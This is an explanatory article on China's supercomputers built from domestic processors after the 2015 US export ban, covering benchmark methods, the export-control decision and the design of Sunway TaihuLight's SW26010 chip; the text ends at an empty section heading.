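# China's domestic-processor supercomputers since the 2015 US export ban, and what they show about AI training

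## How supercomputers are built and measured

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling processors to the centres behind China's fastest computers. Over the following decade Chinese institutions built a series of very large supercomputers, wholly or partly from Chinese-designed chips. The first was Sunway TaihuLight, in 2016. The latest, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached first place in June 2026 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). These machines show what a country can build when it cannot buy the best foreign processors, which bears on whether such a country can train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

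How much these supercomputers show about AI training depends on what their published speeds measure. Two standard tests can give speeds for the same machine that differ by a factor of fifty or more.

### The parts of a machine

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, called nodes, housed in rows of racks. Each node has its own memory and one or more processors, general-purpose chips that run the operating system and the program's logic. Many nodes also have accelerators, chips packed with simple arithmetic units that do the heavy calculation for a host processor. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. A fast internal network, the interconnect, joins the nodes, because nodes running the same program must keep exchanging partial results.

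Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOPS, a teraflop 10^12, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18. Peak performance is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. It is calculated from the number of units and the clock rate. Sustained performance is the speed a real program achieves, which is always lower.

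Peak performance grows in proportion to the number of chips. Sustained performance usually grows more slowly because arithmetic units must wait for data from main memory or other nodes. Main memory can supply only a limited number of bytes per second (its memory bandwidth), and the interconnect between nodes is slower still. Designers reduce this problem by putting small, fast memories on the chip. In most processors this memory is a cache, which the hardware fills automatically. Some chips instead have scratchpad memory, which the programmer must explicitly fill and empty. Designers can also raise memory bandwidth by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor in the same package.

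A speed in FLOPS means little unless the number format is also known. FP64, the 64-bit format, holds about 16 significant decimal digits in 8 bytes, FP32 about seven in 4 bytes, and FP16 about three in 2 bytes. According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025), simulations in physics and chemistry need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while AI programs can use 32 bits and increasingly fewer. A chip can hold many more FP16 arithmetic units than FP64 units because they are much smaller.

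### Bytes per flop

A hypothetical chip has a peak of 1,000 gigaflops in FP64 and a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second. Dividing the bandwidth by the peak gives 0.1 bytes per flop, which means the memory can supply a tenth of a byte for each operation when the chip runs at full speed.

Suppose a processor has a peak speed of 1,000 gigaflops and its memory supplies 100 gigabytes per second. A kernel, the short inner loop in which a program spends most of its time, might read 2 bytes from memory for every operation. It would need 2,000 gigabytes per second to run at peak, so it reaches at most 100 ÷ 2 = 50 gigaflops, or 5 percent of peak. Doubling the arithmetic units without changing the memory leaves the kernel at 50 gigaflops, which is now 2.5 percent of peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth instead makes the kernel run twice as fast.

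Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave this reasoning its usual form:

attainable speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth ÷ bytes per operation)

AMD's four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its two-core predecessor, the X2, but both used the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. To reach peak speed, a kernel had to do at least one operation per byte of memory traffic on the X2 and 4.4 on the X4.

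Ordinary scientific kernels fall far short of that. *Roofline Performance Model* (Kwack, 2025) gives two examples. Adding a multiple of one long list of numbers to another moves 12 bytes per operation and would reach 0.8 percent of peak on the hypothetical chip. A seven-point stencil, which updates each point of a three-dimensional grid from itself and its six neighbours, moves about 2.3 bytes per operation even with ideal use of the cache, and would reach 4.4 percent. Kwack estimates that typical hardware can move 0.1 to 0.2 bytes per operation, and considers improvement unlikely for technical and economic reasons.

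Lower precision changes a kernel's absolute speed more than its share of the chip's peak. In FP16, the example kernel reads half a byte per operation and runs at 200 gigaflops. If the chip's FP16 peak is four times its FP64 peak, as simple scaling would give, that speed is still 5 percent of peak.

### HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a large dense system of linear equations, one in which practically every coefficient is non-zero. According to *HPC Benchmarking* (Dongarra, Heroux and colleagues, 2016), the rules require Gaussian elimination in FP64 throughout and let each site choose the number of equations, *n*. The solution takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, while the data grow only as *n*². Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led the list from June 2013 to November 2015, solved 9.96 million equations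 in 5.4 hours, which took about 6.6 × 10^20 operations, or about 6.6 million for each coefficient in the matrix. A chip can therefore load a block of the matrix and do many calculations on it before it needs main memory again, so HPL runs at a large fraction of peak speed. Machines with accelerators typically reach between a half and two thirds of peak.

In the early 1990s, a machine's HPL ranking was a good guide to its speed on real programs. Dongarra and Heroux (2013) argued in *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* that this was no longer true. Programs that solve differential equations, a large part of scientific computing, do little arithmetic on each number they read from memory, and they read memory in irregular patterns. Accelerators are much better suited to HPL than to these programs. On Titan, an American machine with GPUs, HPL ran all its arithmetic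 on the GPUs, while real programs newly moved to the machine typically ran on the CPUs and used the GPUs only for selected parts. Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, and Heroux warned that designing for a high HPL score could produce the wrong machine for actual users.

Their alternative was High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), which solves a sparse system of equations by repeatedly improving a guess. The matrix has at most 27 non-zero coefficients in each row. Every round reads the matrix from memory again and does one multiplication and one addition per coefficient. Each coefficient takes 8 bytes, so the benchmark needs at least 4 bytes from memory per operation, which would limit the invented chip to at most 2.5 percent of its peak. Each round also adds up numbers from all the nodes, so a slow interconnect lowers the score.

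Tianhe-2 achieved 0.58 petaflops on HPCG, 1.1 percent of its peak. That was still the world's best HPCG result in June 2016. Japan's K computer reached 0.55 petaflops with less than a third of Tianhe-2's HPL speed. A share near 1 percent remains normal for machines built around accelerators. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), the American El Capitan achieved 1,809 petaflops on HPL and 17.4 on HPCG. A low HPCG share therefore suggests a badly built machine only if comparable machines do better. Most programs fall between the two tests. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision (2025)* classes most scientific simulations as limited by memory bandwidth, with a few dense-matrix programs at the other end.

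HPL-MxP is a version of HPL for low-precision hardware. The machine first solves the equations roughly in FP16 or a mixture of formats, then refines the answer in FP64 until it is as accurate as HPL requires. The score is the number of operations in ordinary HPL divided by the total time, whatever formats the machine used. Japan's Fugaku scored about 1 exaflop on HPL-MxP and slightly over 0.4 on HPL.

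HPL-MxP is the closest of the three to AI work, which consists largely of low-precision matrix multiplication, but its scores are also the easiest to inflate. Lockwood notes in *HPL-MxP* that the refinement takes a vanishing share of the time on very large problems, so the test measures little besides low-precision matrix speed. Around late 2025 some sites began to submit runs in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the score for the same problem, and the organisers then required at least FP16. A high HPL-MxP score shows that a machine has many low-precision units and can keep them busy on one favourable task, but not that anyone has trained a large network on it.

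### Strong and weak scaling

Researchers often report results on real programs as scaling efficiencies. In a strong-scaling test, the problem stays the same size as programmers add nodes, and perfect scaling means doubling the nodes halves the time. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows with the number of nodes, so each node keeps the same amount of work, and perfect scaling means the time stays constant.

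Strong scaling is the harder of the two. If a fraction *s* of the work must run on a single processor, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from *N* processors to

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With *s* at 5 percent, 1,000 processors give a speedup of less than 20, and no number of processors gives more than 20. If the problem grows along with the machine, Gustafson's law applies instead and gives a scaled speedup of 950 in the same case (KTH 2018). Neither law includes the time that data spend in the network. In a test on a German cluster, documented in HPC Wiki's *Scaling*, a simple conjugate-gradient program of fixed size ran 63 times faster on 128 processor cores than on one. The speedup fell to 17 on 512 cores and 3 on 2,048, because the nodes spent a growing share of their time exchanging data. When the problem grew with the number of cores, efficiency still fell, to 46 percent at 128 cores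 and 3 percent at 2,048. The program was basic and little tuned, and skilled teams do far better, but the test shows that adding nodes can make a program slower.

In *Overview of Tianhe2 System and Application* (2015), Yutong Lu reported strong-scaling efficiencies of 42.9 to 95.1 percent for a group of programs on Tianhe-2, and weak-scaling efficiencies above 90 percent. Lu is a professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built the machine. These efficiencies compare a program with itself on fewer nodes, so a program that runs at 2 percent of peak on both one node and ten thousand has a perfect weak-scaling efficiency.

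### Making up for a weaker chip

A builder who cannot get the best chip can use more chips, put wider arithmetic units on each one, or spend more effort on software. Most large machines use all three approaches.

A machine with more chips needs more electricity, floor space and networking. Tianhe-2 filled 170 racks and drew 17.8 megawatts, against 8.2 for Titan, the second-fastest machine of the time. Tianhe-2 was about twice as fast on HPL, so its energy efficiency was only a little worse (1.9 gigaflops per watt against 2.1). Scientific Computing World's *US government restricts Intel processors in China* gives an estimate of 600,000 yuan a day for its electricity, then nearly $100,000. More parts also mean more breakdowns, and Lu describes message-passing software from NUDT that lets a program continue after a failure without a restart. Scaling losses also grow with the number of nodes,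 and are worst for problems of fixed size.

Wider vector units apply one instruction to more numbers at once, which raises a chip's peak speed without adding nodes. They help only where a program has enough identical operations to fill them, and Kwack notes that the chip's registers, its innermost storage, use more energy as the units get wider. If memory bandwidth doesn't rise in proportion, bytes per flop fall, as they did on the Opteron. Some chips also have units that multiply small FP16 matrices. Kwack puts the peak of these units on Nvidia's Volta GPU at about 100 teraflops, compared with 15 for ordinary FP32 work, though deep-learning programs often run well below that peak. The FP16 units are of little use for FP64 simulations.

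Software can recover part of the gap between peak and sustained speed, mostly by rearranging a calculation so that it uses each number several times while the number is still on the chip. This lowers the bytes per operation, but only to a point, since a program must load every number at least once. The work takes skilled programmers, and it takes more of their time when a chip has an unusual design. Williams and colleagues found programs harder to move to IBM's Cell processor because its main arithmetic cores had local memories in place of caches. Lu reports that a simulation of combustion in a scramjet, a type of supersonic jet engine, ran 8.6 to 13.9 times faster on Tianhe-2 once its programmers had adapted it to the accelerators. But Chi Xuebin, a deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer network centre, complained in 2014 that some users of the machine would need years,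 or even a decade, to write the necessary code.

### Tianhe-2 in early 2015

Before the export ban, China already had the world's fastest supercomputer, Tianhe-2, at the national supercomputer centre in Guangzhou. It had topped four TOP500 lists in a row by the start of 2015. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) put it at 33.9 petaflops on HPL, almost twice Titan's 17.6. Tianhe-2's HPL result was 62 percent of its 54.9-petaflop peak.

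Intel made all of the chips that did the main calculation. Each of the 16,000 nodes held two Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators, for a total of 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Phis. The three Phis supplied 3.0 of a node's 3.43 teraflops, or 88 percent. The two 12-core Xeons, running at 2.2 gigahertz with eight FP64 operations per core in each clock cycle, supplied 0.42. But the Xeons had most of the memory, 64 of the 88 gigabytes that TOP500 lists for each node. A program that used the Phis had to fit its data into the remaining 24 gigabytes or keep moving data between the two memories.

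Much of the rest of the machine was Chinese, including the interconnect, which NUDT had developed, the operating system, a Chinese version of Linux called Kylin, and 4,096 FT-1500 processors that served as front-end chips. Relying on Intel for the calculation itself was ordinary at the time, when 86 percent of the systems on the TOP500 list used Intel processors. China's engineers had joined 80,000 foreign chips into one working machine but had not yet built one of that size around Chinese compute chips.

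## The 2015 export decision and the chips China already had

A second phase of Tianhe-2 won approval in July 2014. Depei Qian, a computer scientist at Beihang University, described the plan in *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* (2016) (HPC stands for high-performance computing). Engineers would speed up the interconnect, add nodes and replace the Intel Xeon Phi accelerators with the next generation, Knights Landing, roughly doubling the machine's peak performance to between 100 and 110 petaflops. Within weeks of the approval, the United States had begun to block the new accelerators.

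### The refusal and the listing

In August 2014 the US Department of Commerce told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Inspur had worked with NUDT on Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest machine in November 2010. Intel applied, and the department refused. The public learned of this only in April 2015, when Intel confirmed it for The Register's article *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*.

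Tianhe-2's engineers had noticed much sooner. Yutong Lu, the machine's deputy chief designer, said in a July 2015 interview for Scientific Computing World's *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer* that Intel had stopped its support around the end of September 2014. Until then, Intel's staff had been helping NUDT with the first-generation Phi chips, which were often unstable. The refusal therefore deprived NUDT of new accelerators and of technical help with the ones it already owned.

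The formal listing followed on 18 February 2015, when the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List (*Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List*, 2015). American exporters may not send controlled goods to organisations on the list without a licence. The bureau wrote that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

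Nuclear weapons designers can use supercomputers to simulate explosions instead of running tests, which are dangerous, costly and forbidden. The bureau published no evidence that either Tianhe machine did such work. Its rules required only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions by majority vote. The Register asked this committee for its reasons and got no reply. Lu rejected the allegation and said the machine served open basic research, but conceded that the name of the National University of Defense Technology could be sensitive.

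The four institutions needed a licence for every item under the American export regulations, with no exceptions, but officials were to judge each application case by case. This was formally milder than a ban, and milder than the presumption of denial that the bureau applied to the seven Pakistani and Emirati names it added in the same notice. In practice, the Commerce Department had already refused the most important licence, and both Qian and Lu spoke of an embargo. The press noticed the listing only in early April 2015, so some accounts date the ban to that month.

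### What the decision left alone

Intel continued its other business in China. Its Chinese operations brought in $10 billion a year, according to *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015). The week the ban was reported, Intel's chief executive announced a $120 million programme for innovators in the country. In September 2014, a month after the Commerce Department's notice, Intel had agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a fifth of a state-owned venture that ran two Chinese chip designers.

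Inspur, the customer in the refused application, was not on the list, as CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* pointed out. In July 2015 a vice president of Sugon, another Chinese supercomputer maker, told Scientific Computing World that the company relied on Intel and AMD for its commercial machines and kept Chinese processors for national strategic projects. A year later China had a third of the systems on the TOP500 list, and 91 percent of all systems on the list used Intel processors.

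The decision also placed no limit on China's chip factories. NUDT was the only chip designer among the four institutions. The notice named neither the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), which developed the Sunway machines, nor the Shanghai centre that designed their processors. The United States did not list Sunway organisations until 2019, and it listed more in 2021.

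Even for Tianhe-2, the refusal blocked only the accelerators, which provided most of the machine's peak speed. Lu said that Intel had already delivered enough Xeons for the upgrade, and NUDT had finished the new interconnect.

### ShenWei, BlueLight and the state programmes

By 2015 the Chinese government had been funding supercomputers for many years, mainly through the 863 programme, a fund for applied technology that Deng Xiaoping approved in March 1986. According to Qian's *HPC-related R&D in 863 Program* (2010), the science ministry gave 100 million yuan to a project on high-performance computers for 2002 to 2005 and 940 million to its successor for 2006 to 2010, with further money from local governments and other sources. The second project was to produce three machines of about a petaflop each, for centres in Tianjin, Shenzhen and Jinan.

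Each of the three machines was meant to contain some Chinese processors. Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, got most of its speed from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and Chinese FeiTeng chips played a minor role. For Shenzhen, the company then called Dawning (now Sugon) planned a large computing section built from Loongson processors, which Qian expected in 2011. Scientific Computing World later called this plan a false dawn, because the machine Dawning delivered ran on Intel and Nvidia chips.

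The Jinan machine, Sunway BlueLight, did all its calculation on Chinese processors. NRCPC installed it in 2011, and Computerworld reported that it contained 8,704 ShenWei SW1600 chips. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan* gives its HPL speed as 796 teraflops, 74 percent of its 1.07-petaflop peak, which ranked it 14th in the world that November. insideHPC's *China Surprise* (2011) noted that American specialists had not expected the machine. Chinese chip-making was then about three generations behind the leaders.

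The ShenWei line went back to at least 2006. WikiChip's *SunWay* lists two models before the SW1600 and describes several complete redesigns. In *China*, written shortly after the November 2012 TOP500 list, Alspector, Brenner and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, compared the SW1600 with the other processors in supercomputers of the time. The SW1600 had 16 cores, a peak of 140 gigaflops in FP64 and a power draw of 70 watts, or 2 gigaflops per watt. A leading chip, Fujitsu's processor for Japan's K computer, had a peak of 128 gigaflops and reached 2.2 gigaflops per watt. The SW1600 almost matched its energy efficiency despite being made in an older 65-nanometre process, while Fujitsu used a 45-nanometre one.

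About two years before the export decision, Alspector and colleagues reported that China had a stated goal of depending less on foreign technology, and that defence funds had largely paid for the ShenWei and FeiTeng chips. They expected future Chinese supercomputers to increasingly use domestic processors, accelerators and interconnects. The 863 programme's next supercomputing project, which ran from 2011 to 2016, aimed to build 100-petaflop machines and paid for both Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight. A separate national project for core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software paid for TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, according to Dongarra's September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*.

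### Did the ban cause the domestic machines?

Many accounts describe China's domestic supercomputers as a response to the ban. When TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 in June 2016, Jack Dongarra told the blog of the supercomputing conference SC16 (2016) that after the Commerce Department blocked the exports, China invested heavily in supercomputing research and began to replace Intel's chips with its own designs.

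The dates make it very unlikely that the export decision prompted China to develop TaihuLight's processor. Kankanews, a Chinese news site, reported that the complete machine finished its performance tests on 21 December 2015, ten months after the listing and sixteen months after the Commerce Department's notice to Intel. By then the builders had 40,960 working SW26010 processors. *Shenwei-26010* (2021), a paper on the chip, describes it as a development of the SW1600, with 260 cores on more than 500 square millimetres of silicon. A chip of that size normally takes years to design, test and manufacture in quantity.

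Other evidence also suggests that work on TaihuLight started early. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that programmers had begun adapting scientific programs on a pilot system about a year before the paper appeared in June 2016. In July 2015, Scientific Computing World reported that a 100-petaflop machine with a new ShenWei processor should start within a year. Dongarra also mentioned rumours, by then more than a year old, that China was building two machines of that size. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) concluded that the embargo had probably not affected TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already set to use ShenWei chips.

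The ban could still have brought TaihuLight more money in its last year of development. Dongarra found the machine larger than expected and put its total cost at 1.8 billion yuan (about $280 million), including the building and software. He did not compare spending before and after the ban, so an increase is unproven.

The case is much stronger for Tianhe-2. Qian wrote that the American embargo had forced NUDT to change its plan and rely on its own chips for the upgrade. Lu said that before the ban, the last step would have been a simple swap of accelerator cards. Instead, NUDT took a digital signal processor it had developed itself, a type of chip for fast repetitive arithmetic, and adapted it into an accelerator called the Matrix-2000. Its engineers also had to write an operating system, a compiler and mathematical libraries for it. Without the ban, NUDT would have had no need to use this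 chip in Tianhe-2, though it already had the technology and the chip designers.

This difference between the two lines fits their earlier history. The Tianhe and Dawning teams both had plans for Chinese chips, but chose Intel and Nvidia chips for the main calculation while they could buy them. The Sunway team had built its 2011 machine without Intel or Nvidia chips. An export refusal could therefore affect a team that depended on American accelerators much more than one that did not.

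The ban's influence on the next generation, the exascale machines, falls between these two cases. Qian gave the use of "self-controllable technologies" as one motive for China's new supercomputing project, and called this a lesson from the embargo. The project's main task was to build an exascale computer with domestic processors. Dongarra summed up the mood after the listing as "Anything but from the US". Yet strategic studies for the project had begun in 2014, and its organisers submitted the proposal in early 2015, when few people outside the institutions concerned knew of the listing. The government approved it at the end of that year. The wish for independence also predated the ban, as Alspector and colleagues had reported. The embargo gave the planners a concrete reason to exclude American chips, and probably made that exclusion stricter.

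Even so, the break was incomplete. Dongarra's slides show three separate Chinese lines of development and list new processors from the American company AMD, with a question mark, for Sugon's line. In December 2016, half a year after TaihuLight's debut, Qian still listed processors and accelerators among China's technological weaknesses.

### What observers predicted in April 2015

Most commentators expected the ban to help Chinese chip designers. CIO wrote that it could speed up China's processor development, and Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) said it was likely to stimulate such work. The Register called the decision "blowback", the CIA's word for a policy's harmful unintended effects, and predicted that the Chinese government would spend more on a processor industry to rival the American one. By July, The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S.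 Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* had concluded from NUDT's announcement of its accelerator that this had already happened.

That judgement was early. The second phase of Tianhe-2 was due in 2015, according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). Lu expected the embargo to delay it by about a year. In December 2016 Qian promised it for 2017, and HPCwire (2017) reported in September that NUDT had needed about two years after the embargo to produce the replacement. The general forecast is also hard to test. A new ShenWei processor was coming anyway, so TaihuLight would have seemed to confirm the forecast even if the ban had had no effect.

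Burt suggested that NUDT might put Chinese processors into the Tianhe-2 upgrade, which it did. Cavalotti (2015), in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*, a message to a mailing list for builders of computer clusters, correctly predicted that there would be no Tianhe-3 with Xeon Phi chips in the near future and that China would have a clear path to fund its own processors. The Register suggested that a shell company could easily buy Xeons on the open market and ship them to China, but this would not have helped Lu, who already had the Xeons and lacked the accelerators.

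Cavalotti also expected a big loss for Intel, and was partly right. According to the TOP500 article, Intel had sold the chips for Tianhe-2's first phase at a discount of nearly 70 percent and had hoped to make a real profit on the second. The ban blocked that sale. But Intel's share of the TOP500 rose from 86 percent before the ban to 91 percent in June 2016, so the damage did not spread quickly to the rest of its supercomputer business.

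The Register had also written that the ban might slow China's supercomputers slightly in the short term. The delay was about two years for Tianhe-2, a long time for such a machine, but shorter for China as a whole. Feldman thought Tianhe-2 would probably have approached 100 petaflops with Intel's new accelerators well before TaihuLight started work, so the embargo may have postponed China's first machine of that class by some months. China kept first place on the TOP500, because no other country overtook the original Tianhe-2 before TaihuLight replaced it in June 2016.

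## Sunway TaihuLight, 2016: design and benchmark results

TaihuLight took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2016 with 93.0 petaflops on HPL, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2, while using less electricity. On HPCG it was slower than Tianhe-2. Both results are largely due to its designers' decision to fill the processor with arithmetic units and limit its memory.

Outsiders learned most of the details from a report that Dongarra published on 20 June, the day the new list came out. Fu and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Wuxi centre that runs the machine, published their own description a day later.

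### The SW26010 processor

TaihuLight has only one type of compute chip, the SW26010. Its 260 cores form four identical core groups connected by an on-chip network. Each group has one managing core, 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid, and a memory controller with 8 gigabytes of main memory.

The managing core runs Linux and the serial parts of a program, and passes the large loops to the computing cores. Tianhe-2 and Titan used separate chips with separate memories for these two roles. On the SW26010, both kinds of core share main memory, so a program does not have to copy its data to an accelerator and back.

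A computing core works on 256-bit vectors, which hold four FP64 numbers. In each clock cycle it can do a multiplication and an addition on each of the four, which makes eight operations. At 1.45 gigahertz, that gives 11.6 gigaflops. The managing core has two such vector units and reaches 23.2 gigaflops. A core group peaks at 64 × 11.6 + 23.2 = 765.6 gigaflops, and the chip's four core groups together peak at 3.06 teraflops. The computing cores supply 97 percent of that peak.

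TaihuLight's SW26010 chip was no faster in lower precision. *swCaffe* (Fang, Li et al., 2019), a paper on deep-learning software for the machine, gives the same peak speed for FP32 as for FP64. Nvidia's K40m GPU was three times as fast in FP32 as in FP64, and Intel's Knights Landing was twice as fast. The SW26010 also had no FP16 arithmetic, which The Next Platform lists among the additions in its successor. TaihuLight's peak was therefore 125 petaflops for any program, including a neural network that needed only 16 bits.

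### Scratchpads and register links

In an ordinary processor, each core has a data cache. The cache's circuits must record which memory addresses it holds, decide what to discard, and prevent the core from using an outdated copy of data that another core has changed. On a chip with hundreds of cores, this last task takes a lot of circuitry and internal traffic.

Each of the SW26010's computing cores has a 64-kilobyte scratchpad, enough for 8,192 FP64 numbers, instead of a data cache. To simplify the cores further, the designers left out the ability to run operating-system code or handle interrupts, the signals devices send to make a processor respond to them.

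Zheng, Li and colleagues (2015) explained in *Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* why they used scratchpads in an earlier chip with the same layout of four managing and 256 computing cores. Scratchpads are simpler to build than caches, let a program use every byte, and avoid loading data that the program never uses. They also remove the need to keep hundreds of caches consistent. The team, at a state laboratory in Wuxi, first submitted the paper in November 2013, nine months before the Commerce Department's notice to Intel. This timing is further evidence that the design was not a response to the ban.

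Programmers have to rewrite how their programs access memory to use most of the machine's bandwidth. *Sunway 处理器架构分析* (2021), an analysis of the Sunway processors, reports that bulk copies from main memory into the scratchpads of one core group reached 22.6 gigabytes per second in a standard memory test. Ordinary load and store instructions, which move one item at a time, reached only 1.5. A program moved to the machine without this rewriting can therefore lose more than nine tenths of an already small bandwidth. Fang and colleagues advise that each core should move at least 2 kilobytes at a time. The scratchpad can also imitate a cache through software, but Fu and colleagues found this slow. In the SW26010-Pro, the chip's successor, programmers can set aside part of the scratchpad as a real data cache, according to slides from the supercomputing conference SC21 (2021).

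To make up for the small scratchpads, the designers let the computing cores exchange data directly. A core can send a 256-bit vector from its registers to another core in its row or column, or to the whole row or column at once. A message between two cores takes at most 11 clock cycles, while a load from main memory takes more than 120.

To calculate the matrix product C = A × B, for example, each of the 64 cores holds one sixty-fourth of each matrix block. In each of eight steps, one core in every row broadcasts its piece of A along the row, and one core in every column broadcasts its piece of B down the column. All 64 cores then multiply the pieces they have just received and add the result to their own part of C. After the eighth step the block is complete, and the cores have not had to store any data twice.

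The 64 scratchpads act as one store of 4 megabytes. In matrix multiplication, traffic to main memory is inversely proportional to the square root of on-chip storage, so 64 times the storage cuts the traffic to an eighth. Zheng and colleagues measured performance on a slow prototype of their chip, built from 374 programmable chips. Matrix multiplication reached 94 percent of peak performance. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, reached 20.7 percent with the register links and 9.7 percent without them. A grid simulation of electromagnetic waves, which does little arithmetic on each number it reads, reached 2.7 percent.

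The techniques did not help programs that read memory in irregular patterns, such as those that multiply a sparse matrix by a vector. On these programs, the speed of the chips the team compared roughly followed their memory bandwidth. This multiplication is also the core of HPCG, so the designers had good reason to expect a poor score on that benchmark.

### More arithmetic from an older process

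These sacrifices let the designers fit more arithmetic capacity on the silicon. Zheng and colleagues compared their planned 40-nanometre design with two chips then on sale. It would provide 1,000 gigaflops on about 400 square millimetres, or 2.5 gigaflops per square millimetre. Nvidia's M2090 GPU, also made at 40 nanometres, provided 1.3, and a six-core Intel Xeon provided 0.3 despite its newer 32-nanometre process. The figures for the Wuxi chip were projections, because nobody had yet manufactured it.

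For the SW26010, the designers moved to a 28-nanometre process, raised the clock rate by 45 percent, doubled each core's operations per cycle and doubled the scratchpads from 32 to 64 kilobytes. The chip has an area of just over 500 square millimetres and a peak of about 6 gigaflops per square millimetre. Intel's Knights Landing, also released in 2016, was made in a 14-nanometre process, but its peak was only slightly higher, at up to 3.46 teraflops. For FP64 arithmetic alone, the SW26010's simple cores had made up for much of the gap between the Chinese and American factories.

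Simple cores also save power. *Shenwei-26010* puts the chip's peak efficiency at 10.6 gigaflops per watt. *A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing* (2015), by much the same team as the earlier paper, describes the power-saving methods. The chip switches off the clock signal to idle circuits, a technique that covers more than 90 percent of the circuitry in the computing cores. A small buffer keeps instructions that a loop will soon repeat, so the core does not have to fetch and decode them again.

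The same paper describes how the chip handles hardware failures, a growing problem on machines with tens of thousands of chips. Circuits throughout the chip check for errors and correct the minor ones. After a serious error, the hardware can isolate and reset a single computing core, a cluster of 64, or a managing core while the rest of the chip keeps working.

Between the 40-nanometre design and the SW26010, peak speed tripled, but memory bandwidth rose by only a third, from 102.4 to 136.5 gigabytes per second. Zheng and colleagues had already conceded that their 40-nanometre design had the lowest ratio of memory bandwidth to peak speed of the three chips they compared.

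### From one chip to 40,960

A TaihuLight node is one SW26010 with 32 gigabytes of DDR3, a type of memory that was a generation old in 2016. Eight nodes share a board, 32 boards make a supernode of 256 nodes, and four supernodes fill a cabinet. One cabinet has a peak of 3.1 petaflops, about three times that of the whole BlueLight machine of 2011. The full system has 40 computing cabinets, with 40,960 nodes, 10,649,600 cores and a peak of 125.4 petaflops.

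TaihuLight has 1.31 petabytes of memory, an average of about 120 megabytes for each core's share of the program and data. Feldman pointed out that the K computer had 1.4 petabytes with less than a tenth of TaihuLight's peak speed. Feldman also noted that a more reasonable amount of memory would have raised power consumption, so TaihuLight's good energy efficiency came partly from having so little memory.

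The network is fastest within a supernode, where every node has a direct path through the switches to the other 255. A central network joins the 160 supernodes, but Fang and colleagues report that it has only a quarter of the bandwidth needed for all nodes to communicate across supernodes at full speed. Programs therefore run better when nodes that exchange a lot of data are in the same supernode. The makers rate each node's connection at 16 gigabytes per second, but the measured speed was about 12.

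### Chinese and foreign parts

TOP500 described the processors as "exclusively designed and built in China". The design part is well supported. Some observers suspected that the chip descended from Alpha, a processor line of the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. Dongarra, who had asked the Wuxi centre, told The Next Platform that the SW26010 was not an Alpha variant (*A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*). Yet Zheng and colleagues called their own instruction set "Alpha-like". The team had apparently learned from an American design, but it controlled its own instruction set and needed no foreign company's permission to use it.

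There is less evidence about who manufactured the chip. Dongarra's slides from September 2016 describe the fabrication as Chinese but do not name a factory. Feldman wrote that a design centre in Shanghai had manufactured the chip, though design centres do not normally run production lines. The Next Platform later assumed it came from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

The network was at least partly foreign, although the builders called it a custom design and Feldman described it as homegrown. Dongarra told The Next Platform that it looked like InfiniBand, a common standard for fast networks, and that the parts might come from Mellanox, an Israeli-American manufacturer. Mellanox then announced that its technology was in the machine, as insideHPC's *Mellanox Technology Accelerates the World’s Fastest Supercomputer* (2016) reported. Fang and colleagues, who worked with the machine,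 list 56-gigabit InfiniBand cards. Each card carries at most 7 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 14 in both, which fits the measured 12 better than the advertised 16.

It is unclear how much of the network NRCPC developed itself. The Next Platform's *The Nitty Gritty Of The Sunway Exascale System Network And Storage* suggests that the centre licensed InfiniBand technology and developed its own variant. In any case, the 2015 listing left out the Sunway organisations, so it did not forbid the arrangement. The DDR3 memory chips were probably foreign as well, since China had no large producer of them in 2016. TaihuLight therefore showed that China could design a competitive processor for simulations, but not that it could build a whole supercomputer without imports.

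### HPL and power consumption

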